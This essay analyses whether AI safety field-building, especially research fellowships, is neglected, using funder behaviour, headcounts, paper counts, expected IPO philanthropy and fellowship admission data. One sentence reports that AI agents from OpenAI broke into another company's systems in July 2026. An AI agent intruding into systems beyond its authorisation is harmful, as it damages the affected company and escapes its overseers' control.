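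GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) describes how experience changed the organisation's view of how well funders choose projects. GiveWell first thought that charitable money went to projects with good stories, which should leave many well-evidenced but unexciting projects without funding. It then found that the most proven cost-effective programmes could often attract major funders. In 2012 it could not identify any major foundation working on meta-research, the study of how to improve research, but it found several interested funders when it looked more closely.

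Risks that sound far-fetched had funders too. Tens of millions of dollars were going to asteroid detection, and the US government's biodefence budget had grown from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010. GiveWell concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising area everyone had ignored, and that there was no easy way to tell which areas were underfunded.

Brian Tomasik pointed out in a comment on the post that an area can have some funders and still need many more. GiveWell's examples are evidence against the idea that good causes go unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence that each cause receives the right amount of funding. GiveWell still expected some causes to be extremely underfunded relative to others, and it thought that hardly any philanthropists compared causes strategically before choosing one. If that is right, actual funding does not closely match the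 proportional split in the example.

### Why funders still count existing spending

Existing spending is a better guide when other funders have different values. Suppose the funders in the example rate B's importance at 1, but a donor thinks they care too little about the people it helps and rates it at 4. By her values, another million does 4/10 = 0.4 units of good in B and 0.1 in A. If every cause has logarithmic returns and others fund each in proportion to the importance they give it, her best option is the cause with the highest ratio of her importance rating to theirs, which could be large or small.

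She therefore needs to ask why an area has little money. Oehlsen mentions several reasons that have little to do with how much good a grant could do: the people affected live in poor countries or cannot vote where the decisions are made, or the work would help farm animals, which most funders do not consider at all. Other areas may have little money because they are new, technically complex or risky, which is a weaker reason to enter.

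A donor's own values could be mistaken too. In the comments under GiveWell's post, Tomasik argued that charitable giving will look less efficient to people with unusual values, such as those who give great weight to insect suffering. Karnofsky agreed, but added that if an opportunity looks outstanding only because a donor's values differ so much from everyone else's, that is some reason to doubt those values.

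Funders can use spending figures as a first step, as Open Philanthropy did in its work on lead poisoning. Philanthropists spend about 45 cents on reducing lead exposure for each year of healthy life lost to it, according to Oehlsen. The figure is about a hundred times higher for malaria and tuberculosis, and at least a thousand times higher for cancer. More than 95% of the harm from lead occurs outside high-income countries, which may explain much of the difference from cancer. It cannot explain the difference from malaria, which is also concentrated in poorer countries. Past spending on malaria has also reduced the harm that remains, which makes malaria look better funded by this measure.

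The ratio also leaves out tractability, as Oehlsen acknowledges. Open Philanthropy had other evidence on that, including results from Bangladesh, where sellers had used a lead compound to brighten turmeric. A campaign by researchers and the government reduced the share of contaminated samples from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The low spending suggested lead deserved a closer look, and results like this one were a reason to think grants could help.

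The resources already invested in an area are also easier to measure than the value of the next dollar, as Oesterheld notes. Oehlsen's colleagues can often get a rough spending total from public data and conversations with other funders. If a foundation has 200 possible causes and enough staff to study ten of them, even a weak proxy may improve its shortlist. But if the foundation rejects a good cause for being crowded, it never does the study that would have revealed the mistake. A sensible screen would therefore keep a few crowded areas where someone has identified a specific opportunity.

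Existing activity can also help predict what other people will do next. If ten organisations already run similar fellowships, one of them may soon fill the gap that a newcomer has noticed. Feng treats this argument as separate from diminishing returns, and it would hold even if every project did equal good. Feng adds that a grant in a little-known area may attract other donors. That is possible, but the grant could also lead them to assume that the area already has enough support.

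### A field with a few large funders who agree

Counting existing resources is most useful to a donor early in a search across many causes, especially if she knows of a reason for the neglect other than a lack of good opportunities. It is less useful once she can examine individual projects, or when she shares the aims and information of the funders who provided those resources. Much of the money for AI safety field-building comes from a few large funders whose aims overlap. If one type of programme receives less than another, that may well be because these funders judged it less promising.

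They may still have judged wrongly. The method with the 1,000-unit threshold covers Open Philanthropy's global health grants, and AI safety has no comparable unit for measuring success. Agreement among funders also isn't strong evidence if they rely on the same advisers. If five foundations reject an idea after each investigating it, that is good reason for caution, but if they all relied on the same memo, the other four rejections add little to the first. In a field with few funders, there may be nobody else able to correct a shared mistake. GiveWell observed that one or two major funders are enough to turn an underfunded cause into an overfunded one.

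An independent donor may also have less influence over where money goes than she expects. Suppose she gives $11 million to cause A in the earlier example. The total is now $121 million, and the other funders want to divide it ten to one, so they move $1 million of their own money from A to B, leaving $110 million for A and $11 million for B. If she gives the $11 million to B instead, they move all $10 million of their own money from B to A, and the result is the same. Her gift increases the total, but her choice between the causes makes no difference.

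Real grantmakers adjust less precisely, because they make commitments in advance and may not hear about her gift. But the example still gives independent donors a reason to look for projects the main funders would not support at all. A donor who agrees with those funders can ask them which of their grantees could use more money.

Gaps in such a field are also hard to interpret from outside. GiveWell found that charities tend to write proposals only after a funder has shown strong interest. If nobody runs a fellowship for journalists, the idea may be poor, or no funder may have asked for one. The planner with thirty places can ask a grantmaker which explanation is right. If the grantmaker says nobody suitable has applied, the planner may have found a real opening. If the grantmaker has considered the idea and expects such fellows to achieve little, the planner needs a reason to think that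 judgement is wrong.

She should also ask about money not yet spent. A dominant funder can double its support for a type of programme within a year, or withdraw it. Oehlsen therefore includes the attention a problem is likely to receive in future when judging how neglected it is. For a fellowship starting in early 2027, the grants funders have already promised for that year are more relevant than the total for 2025.

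## How much has AI safety grown, and against what should it be measured?

One analyst estimates that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from about 300 to about 600, and other work, mainly on policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to about 500. For the 2025 estimate, the analyst searched the web for safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. The list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

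The field grew by 40% a year if both totals are right, but the 2022 figure for non-technical work was probably too low. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list, so if the earlier figure of 100 was right, they would have had to triple in size. The analyst modelled technical staff numbers from 2010 onwards and found growth of about 21% a year. Projecting the whole field forward at 21% to 40% a year gives about 1,300 to 1,500 people in 2026.

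### Who counts as working on AI safety?

The 2025 list contains some plain errors. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list counts 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups. The overcounts and undercounts partly cancel out.

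Decisions about whom to include can change the total more. The technical list covers some field-builders, such as 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, but leaves out fellows. If 2,000 fellows each work for three months in 2026, they will do about 500 years of full-time work, almost half as much as everyone on the 2025 list did in a year.

AI companies' safety teams make less difference to the total. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, or 90 in total. One reader thought DeepMind alone had more than 40, and the non-technical list has nobody from Anthropic. But even if the true figure for technical staff were three times as high, the total for the field would rise by only about a sixth. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people in the industry focus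 on safety and suggested they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Counting university researchers could change the estimate of the field's size much more, because many of them work on related problems without belonging to a safety organisation. If there were 5,000 such researchers and an hour of their work were worth a fifth as much as a specialist's, they would add the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and nearly double the field. If it were worth a fiftieth, they would add only 100.

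People disagree about this discount because they disagree about what the problem is like. Some safety researchers think making advanced AI safe takes focused attention, so work with another purpose will rarely solve the central difficulties. One of them guessed several years ago that people connected with effective altruism did about 70% of all safety work, measured by its value. Others point to commercial reasons for making AI reliable. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans needs to know when an image differs too much from the system's training images, and researchers who worry about advanced AI also study how systems fail in unfamiliar situations.

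80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who work on a problem directly. If much of the progress comes from elsewhere, it gives the problem a lower tractability score, because doubling the direct effort would speed up progress by less. An analyst could instead include outside work at a discount, as long as she used the same total to score both neglectedness and tractability.

### Counting papers

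Conference papers offer a way to measure the field without relying on a list of organisations. Researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. "AI safety" covered the risks of the most advanced systems and of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

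| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while the estimated number of people in the field less than tripled. Most of the new papers came from people outside the specialist organisations, so specialists probably did not become five times as productive. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, about 16% did (150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available). The number of papers without such a link rose from four to about 800.

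The 16% is a lower bound, since the search for links missed around a tenth of affiliations. It also excludes earlier influence that affiliations don't show. For example, someone who attends a fellowship, returns to a university and publishes a safety paper three years later may list only the university. But the figures suggest that a count of specialist organisations now misses most of the conference research on AI safety.

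The growth is also uneven. Across all eight years, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, and 457 were about training systems to behave as intended. Only nine were about AI control, or keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Some of this gap reflects where people publish, since much safety research appears as preprints, reports or blog posts. The classifier did not score the conference papers for relevance to catastrophic risks, so many of them may have little to do with those risks.

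The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a much broader definition that covers most subjects people link to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over the period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest grew too. ETO's data end before the sharp rise in the conference share and exclude articles published only in Chinese.

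### Large compared with what?

AI safety is much more crowded than it used to be. If the number of technical staff has grown steadily by 21% a year, the total effort put into technical safety since the field began has grown at about the same rate, and was about 77% higher in 2025 than in 2022. If returns are logarithmic, another year of work on the same questions was worth about 44% less in 2025 than in 2022. The fall would have been smaller if new AI systems had raised important new questions in the meantime.

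AI safety can grow in absolute terms and still shrink relative to AI development if development grows faster. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on building AI, or one safety worker for every 50 developers. If safety triples to 3,000 people while development grows fivefold to 250,000, there will be one safety worker for about every 83 developers.

AI safety may be growing more slowly than AI as a whole. The research firm Gartner projects that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, 44% more than the year before, according to LiveMint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?*. At that rate, spending would triple in three years, while technical safety staff, growing by 21% a year, would increase by 77%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings since 2010 for people who design, train or deploy AI systems. The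 number of postings is not the number of workers, and it covers 16 years, but AI developers clearly far outnumber the people on the safety list.

By contrast, safety's share of conference papers has risen about 25-fold since 2019. Safety could still be falling behind in money and people, because much of the spending goes on chips and data centres, which produce no papers, and AI companies may not publish what their developers do. Anyone who says that safety is falling behind should therefore specify whether they mean money, people or publications.

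Anyone who compares AI safety with AI development should also explain why the ratio matters. If there is a fixed set of safety problems to solve, progress depends on how many people work on them, regardless of how many build AI. The ratio matters more if each new type of system needs its own tests and safeguards, or if faster development leaves less time to finish the work. Part of the $2.52 trillion in AI spending pays for ordinary business uses of existing systems, which may create little extra work for people studying catastrophic risks.

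A donor choosing between causes needs to compare AI safety with other global problems. Rough estimates put 2022 spending at $300 million for AI safety and $1 billion for the most extreme biological risks. Suppose both have logarithmic returns and biological spending stays at $1 billion. A donor who thinks the two are equally important and tractable should switch to biological risks once AI safety also receives $1 billion. A donor who thinks AI safety work is ten times as valuable at equal funding should switch at $10 billion. Someone with a biology degree might reasonably switch sooner than either.

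AI safety's growth can also be measured against what the problem requires. By this standard, some people would call the field neglected until it resembles the effort against climate change or the American defence system. At that scale, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law, and engineers would do useful work simply because it was their job. The world would have backup plans and be at least plausibly on course to deal with the problem.

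The economics paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* gives one way to estimate how much spending is justified. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, and the paper argues that spending 5% of GDP annually to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile. For comparison, it estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

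Five percent of an economy of about $30 trillion is $1.5 trillion a year, thousands of times what donors spend on AI safety. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the best available projects could remove only a tenth of it, they would be worth about a tenth as much. The estimate also depends on how large the risk is. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%. People who expect a high risk are more likely to choose such work, so the survey's median is not a neutral figure.

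Two well-informed people can disagree about whether AI safety is still neglected because they use different comparisons. One may mean that AI safety is no longer automatically a better choice than every other cause, so someone with a strong advantage in another area should work there. The other may mean that society is not doing nearly enough about AI safety. Both can be right, but the planner can't tell from either claim whether her fellowship would add anything.

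### Money spent and money promised

Donors' spending on AI safety grew quickly until 2022. One estimate put it at about $9 million in 2017, and another at about $40 million from effective altruist donors in 2019. Estimates for 2022 ranged from about $200 million to $300 million, partly because people disagreed about how much general community-building to include. Both 2022 figures include about $50 million for AI companies' own safety teams.

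About $100 million of the 2022 money came from donors connected with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. On the higher estimate, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided about $115 million, which was roughly half of the charitable money and almost all of what remained without FTX. The estimate left out many smaller donors, but acknowledgements in the conference papers show a similar concentration. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. The field-building grants that Bergal's team made in 2025 came to at least half of all AI safety spending in 2022.

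David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump, blames public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping think tanks and charities that warn about AI. The total is hard to interpret without knowing what period it covers and who received the money. If donors spent $1 billion over ten years, they spent an average of $100 million a year. Any research grants included in the total may have done nothing to influence the public. The sum could still be large for political advocacy, but it is tiny next to the $2.52 trillion in AI spending that Gartner projects for 2026 alone.

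Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock-market debut on November 19, 2026. The $81 billion offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to LiveMint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by KSL. They have not reserved this money for AI safety, and it could go to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare.

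Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into a public benefit fund. Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund will support other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs (Bradley Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Independent safety organisations may therefore receive little of it. The foundation that controls OpenAI also owns 26% of that company, a stake worth about $130 billion when Olson wrote.

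| Source of money | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Any charitable cause |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the offer price | Mainly work other than Anthropic's own safety research |
| Coefficient Giving's field-building grants | Over $150 million in 2025 | AI safety and related field-building |

The first two amounts are stocks of wealth, and the third is a year's spending. If the co-founders gave away $112 billion evenly over twenty years, they would give $5.6 billion a year. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). This projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. It covers all causes and may include some of the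 money already pledged, so it doesn't belong in a total with the other sums.

Even 1% of the $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, more than the highest estimate for 2022, and 5% would give it $2 billion. Nobody knows what share it will receive, though many of the likely donors work in AI and some have close ties to effective altruism. Berger thinks Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but does not expect it to dominate, so the field could come to depend less on one funder.

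The money will take time to arrive. According to LiveMint, Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Anthropic requires many of them to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

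Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from a version of the prospectus that predates the final price. Up to 1.6 billion shares held by employees and other investors could become available for sale in the first 76 days, and up to 3 billion more after first-quarter 2027 results or on the 180th day, whichever comes first. These figures are limits on sales, not forecasts of sales or donations. The co-founders, who have made the largest pledge, cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

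Share prices could also change before then. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day and fell by as much as 10% in early trading the next morning. A 10% fall from the offer price would reduce the value of the co-founders' pledge by about $11 billion. Stan points out that if most funding for organisations that scrutinise AI companies comes from AI wealth, a fall in those companies' share prices would also reduce the money available to scrutinise them. One such organisation is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds and which helped to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

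### Is it better to act before the money arrives?

Future crowding alone does not show that people should work on AI safety now rather than later, though people sometimes argue that it does. Suppose the outcome depends only on the total amount of safety work done by a decisive date, such as the day a company releases a very powerful system. Then equally productive researcher-years in 2027 and 2029 do equal good, because each adds the same amount to the total.

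Suppose total effort reaches 2,000 researcher-years by the end of 2027, 4,000 by the end of 2028 and 8,000 by the end of 2029, the decisive date. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so an extra researcher-year does 8,000/R units of good, where R is the total on the decisive date. An extra researcher-year is then worth 8,000/8,000 = 1 unit whether the work is done in 2027 or 2029, because either way it is one of 8,000 by the decisive date. Using the 2027 total for work done in 2027 would give 8,000/2,000 = 4 units, which is four times too high. Expected growth therefore reduces the value of acting now as well as the value of acting later.

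Early work is worth more if its benefits begin sooner. For example, AI systems might cause harm every year, with each year's harm depending on how much safety work people have done by then. The extra researcher-year in 2027 would then do 4 units of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 1 in 2029, for a total of 7, while the extra researcher-year in 2029 would still do only 1.

Uncertainty about the date has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the decisive date is the end of 2027 and a 75% chance of the end of 2029. The extra year of work in 2027 is worth 4 units in the first case and 1 in the second, or 1.75 on average. The extra year in 2029 comes too late to be worth anything in the first case and is worth 1 unit in the second, or 0.75 on average.

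| What the outcome depends on | One more researcher-year in 2027 | One more researcher-year in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort by the end of 2029 | 1 | 1 |
| Total effort by the end of each year | 7 | 1 |
| Total effort by an uncertain date (25% end of 2027, 75% end of 2029) | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Early work can also compound, which is the usual argument for field-building. If the planner's fellowship leads seven more people to start safety jobs in January 2028, they will do 14 researcher-years of work by the end of 2029, compared with seven if they start a year later. The gain is larger if they also train others. But if all seven would have started in January 2029 anyway, the fellowship adds only seven researcher-years.

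Money can compound too, which may favour waiting. A donor whose investments grow by 10% a year while salaries in AI safety rise by 5% can pay for more work next year than this year. If salaries rise by 20%, she should hire sooner. Later researchers may also be better informed, since they can study the systems that cause concern instead of guessing what they will be like. In the first row of the table, that would make the later year of work worth more than the earlier one.

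The expected money makes some early projects more valuable and others less so. If a well-funded organisation will do the same work next year anyway, a project's benefit may last only until then. A project that helps later donors spend well can keep adding value after their money arrives. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

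GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, has already begun preparing in case donations grow. Recipients need mobile phones to get the money, and a shortage of phones could become a bottleneck, so the charity arranged investment in a supply chain that could provide many more. A field-builder could prepare in a similar way by training people to run programmes or supervise research. Some of that preparation will have been wasted if the donations never come, and Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's president, describes his optimism as cautious.

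The planner cannot rely on this money for her first cohort. Her fellowship is due to start in early 2027, when many Anthropic employees will still be unable to sell or donate most of their shares and the co-founders will be months from the end of their restrictions. She will need to raise most of her $1.2 million elsewhere. If she can run the fellowship just as well in 2028 and her fellows would lose nothing by waiting, the new donors are a reason to delay. If the first cohort would produce supervisors whom larger programmes will need in 2028, she has a stronger case for starting on schedule.

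## How can one test whether a kind of programme is already well supplied?

In a 2026 review of talent constraints, Weronika Żurek reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which looks like a shortage of places. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which looks like a surplus.

Both can happen at once, partly because the same people apply to several programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is an applicant's account of applying to SPAR, a mentored research programme, and then using a rewritten CV for all the other fellowships it lists.

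Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, which have 30 places each. Each fellowship can accept only 3% of its applicants, but the 300 places are enough for 30% of them. If only 250 of the 1,000 are good enough, the fellowships will admit 25 people each on average, or 2.5% of applicants, and 50 places will stay empty.

Acceptance rates also fall when more people hear about a programme. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Applications grew much faster than places, but the rates don't show whether the extra applicants were excellent, unsuitable, or also applying to other programmes.

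To find out whether fellowships are well supplied, the planner with thirty places needs to know how good the applicants just below the cut-off are, what rejected applicants do next, and how the weakest admitted applicants turn out. She should also ask whether places stay empty and how much more money existing programmes could use.

### Applicants just below the cut-off

If a fellowship with 30 places rates the applicants it ranked 31st to 60th almost as highly as the people it admitted, another 30 places would probably do almost as much good per person. If quality drops sharply after the 30th applicant, a second fellowship of the same kind would have to train weaker people or draw stronger ones away from the first.

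The best-known argument that uses rejected applicants as evidence is Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, and thought its current applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He also knew of people he thought could contribute but who had been turned down by MATS, other training programmes and AI companies. His best guess was that the field had two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher one was for people who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

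Hobbhahn concluded that the field would lose little by funding new organisations, even if more than half of them failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work. Some people objected that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value. He replied that it is hard to predict who they will be, so the field should give more people a chance.

He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate and that, as a founder, he was biased. He may also have counted some people several times, since MATS, Redwood and Anthropic could all have rejected the same person.

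The supply of fellowships has grown a lot since 2023. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, Anthropic is expanding its own fellowship, and OpenAI's runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Hobbhahn mainly wanted more organisations that could employ people full-time, though he would also have welcomed more training programmes. Each new fellowship adds to the number of trained people looking for work, so his argument now supports new employers more strongly than new fellowships.

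Many people still come close to getting a place. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, 600 reached the last stage and 120 received offers, leaving about 480 finalists without one. But MATS advanced roughly the top 600 by score, so the number of finalists reflects how large a final round it chose to run rather than how many people met a fixed standard.

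Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote, when the programme was accepting about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find better options. Some already had experience in AI safety research.

Selectors also make mistakes, which makes it more likely that near-misses are as good as the last people admitted. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average change between the initial and later ratings was close to zero, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and one of the two strongest performers had initially seemed "below average". If selectors typically make errors of this size, they can't reliably tell the 28th-ranked applicant from the 33rd, though they may still be right that the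 300th is weaker.

Programmes also disagree about what to look for. MATS staff report that mentors' ratings and coding-test scores have risen over time. One employer in the field thinks the typical participant has got worse, because newer fellows know and care less about why AI might be an existential risk. If the planner wanted people with that understanding, she would learn little about the supply of candidates for her own programme from a list of applicants MATS narrowly rejected, ranked by coding ability.

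### What rejected applicants do next

One test is to track what happens to strong applicants who narrowly miss out on a fellowship. If most of them soon find a place or a job elsewhere in the field, there is little need for another fellowship. If most leave for other careers permanently, the field may be losing people it could have used.

Programmes have published almost nothing on this. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Yet by her account, all 17 score applicants numerically, reject a large majority of them and keep their contact details.

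The anecdotal evidence is mixed. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* warned that when 300 to 500 people apply for each job, employers reject candidates as capable as the ones they hire, and some of those rejected eventually leave for other fields. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, a data scientist who had led a team described a year and a half of rejections from safety organisations. He later added that the post had connected him with a good position, so anyone who had followed up before then would have counted him as lost to the field.

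Even careful follow-up of rejected applicants would need interpretation. If an applicant whom one fellowship narrowly rejects gets into another and does well, that is a reason to be glad the second fellowship exists, but also to doubt that the field needs a third. Applicants who leave the field after a rejection may have been less interested from the start, and some would have left even if they had been accepted.

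An alumni survey by MATS gives indirect evidence, since 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But they may have been willing to work unpaid because they had no other way to get a good mentor, in which case their place in the programme was especially valuable to them.

### The weakest people admitted

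If a fellowship adds five places, the extra people will probably resemble the last five it admitted more than the first five. The later careers of those last five are therefore a good guide to what more places would achieve, but programmes usually publish averages for all their alumni instead.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. The table compares this estimate with individual programmes' own figures.

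| Programme | Reported outcome | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fellowships combined | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety | Clay's quick classification of LinkedIn profiles |
| MATS | 80% of alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety | MATS's own reporting |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) counted as successes | Donation appeal |
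| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Over 80% produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic full-time | Anthropic's own announcement |

Several of these figures probably overstate success. People who stay in AI safety have more reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay judged by eye, with no formal definition, who counted as working in the field. MATS's 2025 alumni survey received 123 replies. In each of the nine cohorts in the unsigned analysis, at least 83% of respondents said they worked for an AI safety organisation. The analysis treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

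The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV, with 30. Better skills make a person more useful in any job. A stronger CV may only help one applicant beat another to the same job, although it can also save employers time comparing candidates.

Past placement rates may be a poor guide to how many of this year's fellows will find jobs. If the field grows from about 1,100 people in 2025 to between 1,300 and 1,500 in 2026, it will add 200 to 400 posts, enough for only 8% to 20% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships. The true share should be higher, because some existing staff will leave, the count omits many jobs in universities and governments, and some people will finish more than one fellowship. But an 80% placement rate from smaller, earlier cohorts could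 fall a long way before anyone publishes a new figure.

In Clay's data, 72 fellows (11.1%) went on to another fellowship instead of a job, including 20.2% of ERA alumni. He found this inefficient because all nine programmes are supposed to lead directly to employment. One commenter was not surprised that some people need six months of funding and mentorship, rather than three, to change careers. Employers could help settle the question by saying whether they had turned these people down, and why.

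Pivotal, a research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and its staff think the last person they admitted was about as strong after this growth as before it. If they are right, the number of good applicants kept up with the number of places, at least until 2025.

A fellowship can be worth running even if its weakest participants gain little. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, expects the best three people in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Founders are the obvious example of such people. In MATS's 2024 alumni report, 16 respondents (20%) described an additional outcome such as starting an organisation, and one wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A planner deciding whether to found a fellowship would have to consider these exceptional participants, but a funder deciding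 whether to enlarge one should mostly consider the lowest-ranked participants, provided that selectors can recognise the best applicants.

The selector at ML4Good thinks the ratings predict performance, and couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of a cohort who had gone on to perform in the top tenth. But a cohort of 15 has only one or two people in its lowest tenth. Even if the ratings had no predictive value, each of those people would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top tenth, so it would take many cohorts to notice that the ratings had failed.

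### Places that stay empty

If a programme rejects hundreds of people and still has empty places, its organisers have decided that leaving a place empty is better than giving it to the next person on their list. The selector from ML4Good describes a course that receives 100 applications, finds 15 applicants who pass a fixed standard, and runs with those 15 although it could have taken 25. A donor who paid for ten more places on that course would not increase the number of people trained.

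Żurek found unused capacity at many research fellowships and at some of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships she identified. This finding is the best evidence so far that ordinary research fellowships are well supplied with places. Another research fellowship with the same standard, advertised to the same audience, would mostly compete for people who already have offers. But Żurek had not yet published the underlying data when she wrote, and she did not say how many places were empty.

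The evidence also depends on whether programmes set the right admissions standard. If their ratings predict later performance only moderately well, some of the applicants they reject would do as well as those they admit. Existing programmes could then train more people by admitting applicants with slightly lower ratings and checking how they perform, which would cost less than starting a new fellowship.

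Lowering the bar for admission has a downside when each fellow takes up a mentor's time. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that mentors are MATS's main clients, that they volunteer their time, and that the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. A place at a programme like this may stay empty because one mentor liked none of the remaining candidates, even though another mentor might have taken several of them.

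Places can also go unfilled because someone with several offers withdraws shortly before the start. A programme with no empty places may have accepted weaker applicants to fill them, or chosen its size only after seeing who applied. The planner should therefore ask each fellowship how many places it had the mentors and money to support, and when it found out that some would go unused.

### What organisations could do with more money

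If an existing fellowship could train 25 more good people for $1 million, a donor might do better to expand it than to fund a new one. If it would spend the money mainly on higher stipends for the same fellows, it has little room for more funding. Donors can ask organisations how they would spend the money, but few will admit that they don't need it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that because some donors want to pay only for work that would not happen without them, organisations seeking their money have an incentive to spend secure income on lesser projects and leave their most valuable one unfunded. Filling that gap will look very valuable, even though the organisation could have paid for the project itself.

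A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd compared fellowships with other AI safety interventions, such as academic grants and mass messaging, and described most of the others as "also saturated with funding at the moment". The word "also" suggests that he thinks fellowships have plenty of money too. In that case, something other than money, such as mentors' time, would limit how many good fellows the programmes can train, though additional fellows could still be valuable.

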